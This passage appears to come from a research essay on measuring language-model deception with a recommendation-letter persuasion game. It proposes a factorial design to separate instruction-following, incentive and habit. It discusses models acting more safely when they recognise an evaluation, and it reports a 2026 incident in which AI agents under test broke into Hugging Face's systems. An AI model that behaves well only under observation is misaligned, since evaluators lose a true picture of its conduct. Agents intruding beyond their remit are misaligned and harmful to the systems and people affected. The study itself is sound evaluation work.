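Taylor and Bergen found a related effect in Matching Pennies. Llama 3 70B made significantly fewer false announcements when they told it more explicitly what the other player knew. They point out that the model may have been responding to the other player's knowledge or just to the more explicit prompt.

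The letter game could include the same comparison. The professor would write about the same weak student to two employers, one who has only the letter and one who already has her file. If the lie rate hardly differed between the two, the false recommendations would look more like a habit of praising students than an attempt to influence the employer. In another version, the professor could learn that the employer has filled the post and will not read the letter.

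### From the game to a deployed model

A prompt that sets out two players, a prior and payoffs of 1 and −1 is easy to recognise as an experiment. Shi and colleagues report that Fan and colleagues (2025) found models behaving more safely when they recognised an evaluation, and that reasoning models recognised evaluations 16 per cent more often. If a model recognises the game in a share $r$ of cases, the measured lie rate is

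$$y=r\,y_{\text{test}}+(1-r)\,y_{\text{real}},$$

where $y_{\text{test}}$ is the lie rate when it recognises a test and $y_{\text{real}}$ the rate when it does not. Suppose the measured rate is 0.05 and the model recognises the game nine times in ten. Its lie rate in the remaining cases could then be anything from zero to 0.5.

Recognizing the game might also raise the lie rate, because a model could treat it like poker, where bluffing is part of the rules, and still be honest with a real employer. Since the error can go in either direction, an experimenter cannot treat the measured rate as an upper or a lower limit on how often the model would lie outside the game. A more realistic test would help, such as an ordinary request for a recommendation letter with the student's file attached and no mention of a game. The incentive would then have to come from a natural detail, like a department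 that advertises how many of its graduates find jobs.

The models in these studies also differ from the systems people now use. Li and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, and most of Taylor and Bergen's models date from 2023 to early 2025. Shkolnikov's two models are recent but much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Taylor and Bergen found no steady trend with size even within the Gemma 3 family, so results from small models are a poor guide to what large ones will do.

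A deployed model is often one part of a larger system, which may keep calling the model until it completes a task. Shkolnikov makes this point about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The prompt supplied the goal, and the surrounding software kept the agents working towards it. He treats the incident as strong evidence of capability and of a control problem, but not of malicious or deceptive goals in the models themselves. The search for writing styles in the letter game is a much simpler system of this kind, and its lie rate measures the whole system rather than the model alone. That rate may be more relevant to somebody deciding whether to trust the letters.

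### A stronger design

The main advantage of persuasion games is that an experimenter can change one feature at a time and calculate in advance what a self-interested sender should do. A stronger study would give the model the same student files in every version of the game and vary five features.

| Feature | Versions | What a change in the lie rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The prompt allows false information, or does not mention it | The model is following instructions |
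| Interests | The professor gains from every hire, or only from strong ones | The model responds to the incentive |
| Scheme | The employer sees the professor's measured truth and lie rates, or does not | The model takes account of how far the employer will trust it |
| Prior | One student in five, one in three or two in five is strong | The model is calculating and not repeating a fixed answer |
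| Employer's knowledge | The employer has only the letter, or also the student's file | The model is trying to change a belief |

In the version with a disclosed scheme, the professor must know that the employer will see the rates. Otherwise disclosure could affect only the employer's decisions.

Combining all the features gives 48 versions, so using 60 weak students in each would require 2,880 letters per model. That is practical with language models, though it would be expensive with people. Because every version uses the same files, the experimenter should treat the student, not the letter, as the unit of analysis. Shkolnikov does the equivalent with his trading scenarios.

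Suppose a model playing the professor recommends 50 per cent of weak students when it has permission to mislead and gains from every hire. The rate falls to 20 per cent without permission, and to 15 per cent when the model also shares the employer's interests. Permission accounts for 30 points and the conflict of interest for only 5. The remaining 15 cannot be strategic, because false recommendations hurt the professor when interests are shared. They might come from misread files or a general habit of praising students. The 50 per cent figure alone would therefore be a very misleading measure of the model's own tendency to lie.

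The experimenter should score each letter separately for false statements, omitted unfavourable facts and the error it causes in the receiver's belief. Without separate scores, the experimenter could not tell whether a change that reduced lies had only led the model to leave more out. Any instruction about honesty should come at the step where the model writes its message. Taylor and Bergen are inconsistent about whether their reminder that lying is wrong came at that step or at the earlier choice of action. If it came with the choice, it may have changed what the models did as well as what they said about it.

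A variation on the game could measure how strongly a model resists lying. The lie rate against a strategic employer may not reveal this, because such an employer trusts a more scrupulous professor more. The experimenter can remove this effect by replacing the employer with a fixed rule that hires each recommended student with a stated probability $h$ and hires nobody else. A false recommendation then gains the professor $h$ on average. If lying also causes him discomfort equivalent to losing $c$, he will lie only when $h$ is greater than $c$.

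The experimenter could raise $h$ in steps from 0.1 to 1 to find the point at which the model starts to recommend weak students. One model might start at 0.2 and another at 0.9. If a model understood the payoffs and had permission to lie, but still refused to lie when a hire was certain, that would be much stronger evidence of honesty than a low lie rate in the original game.
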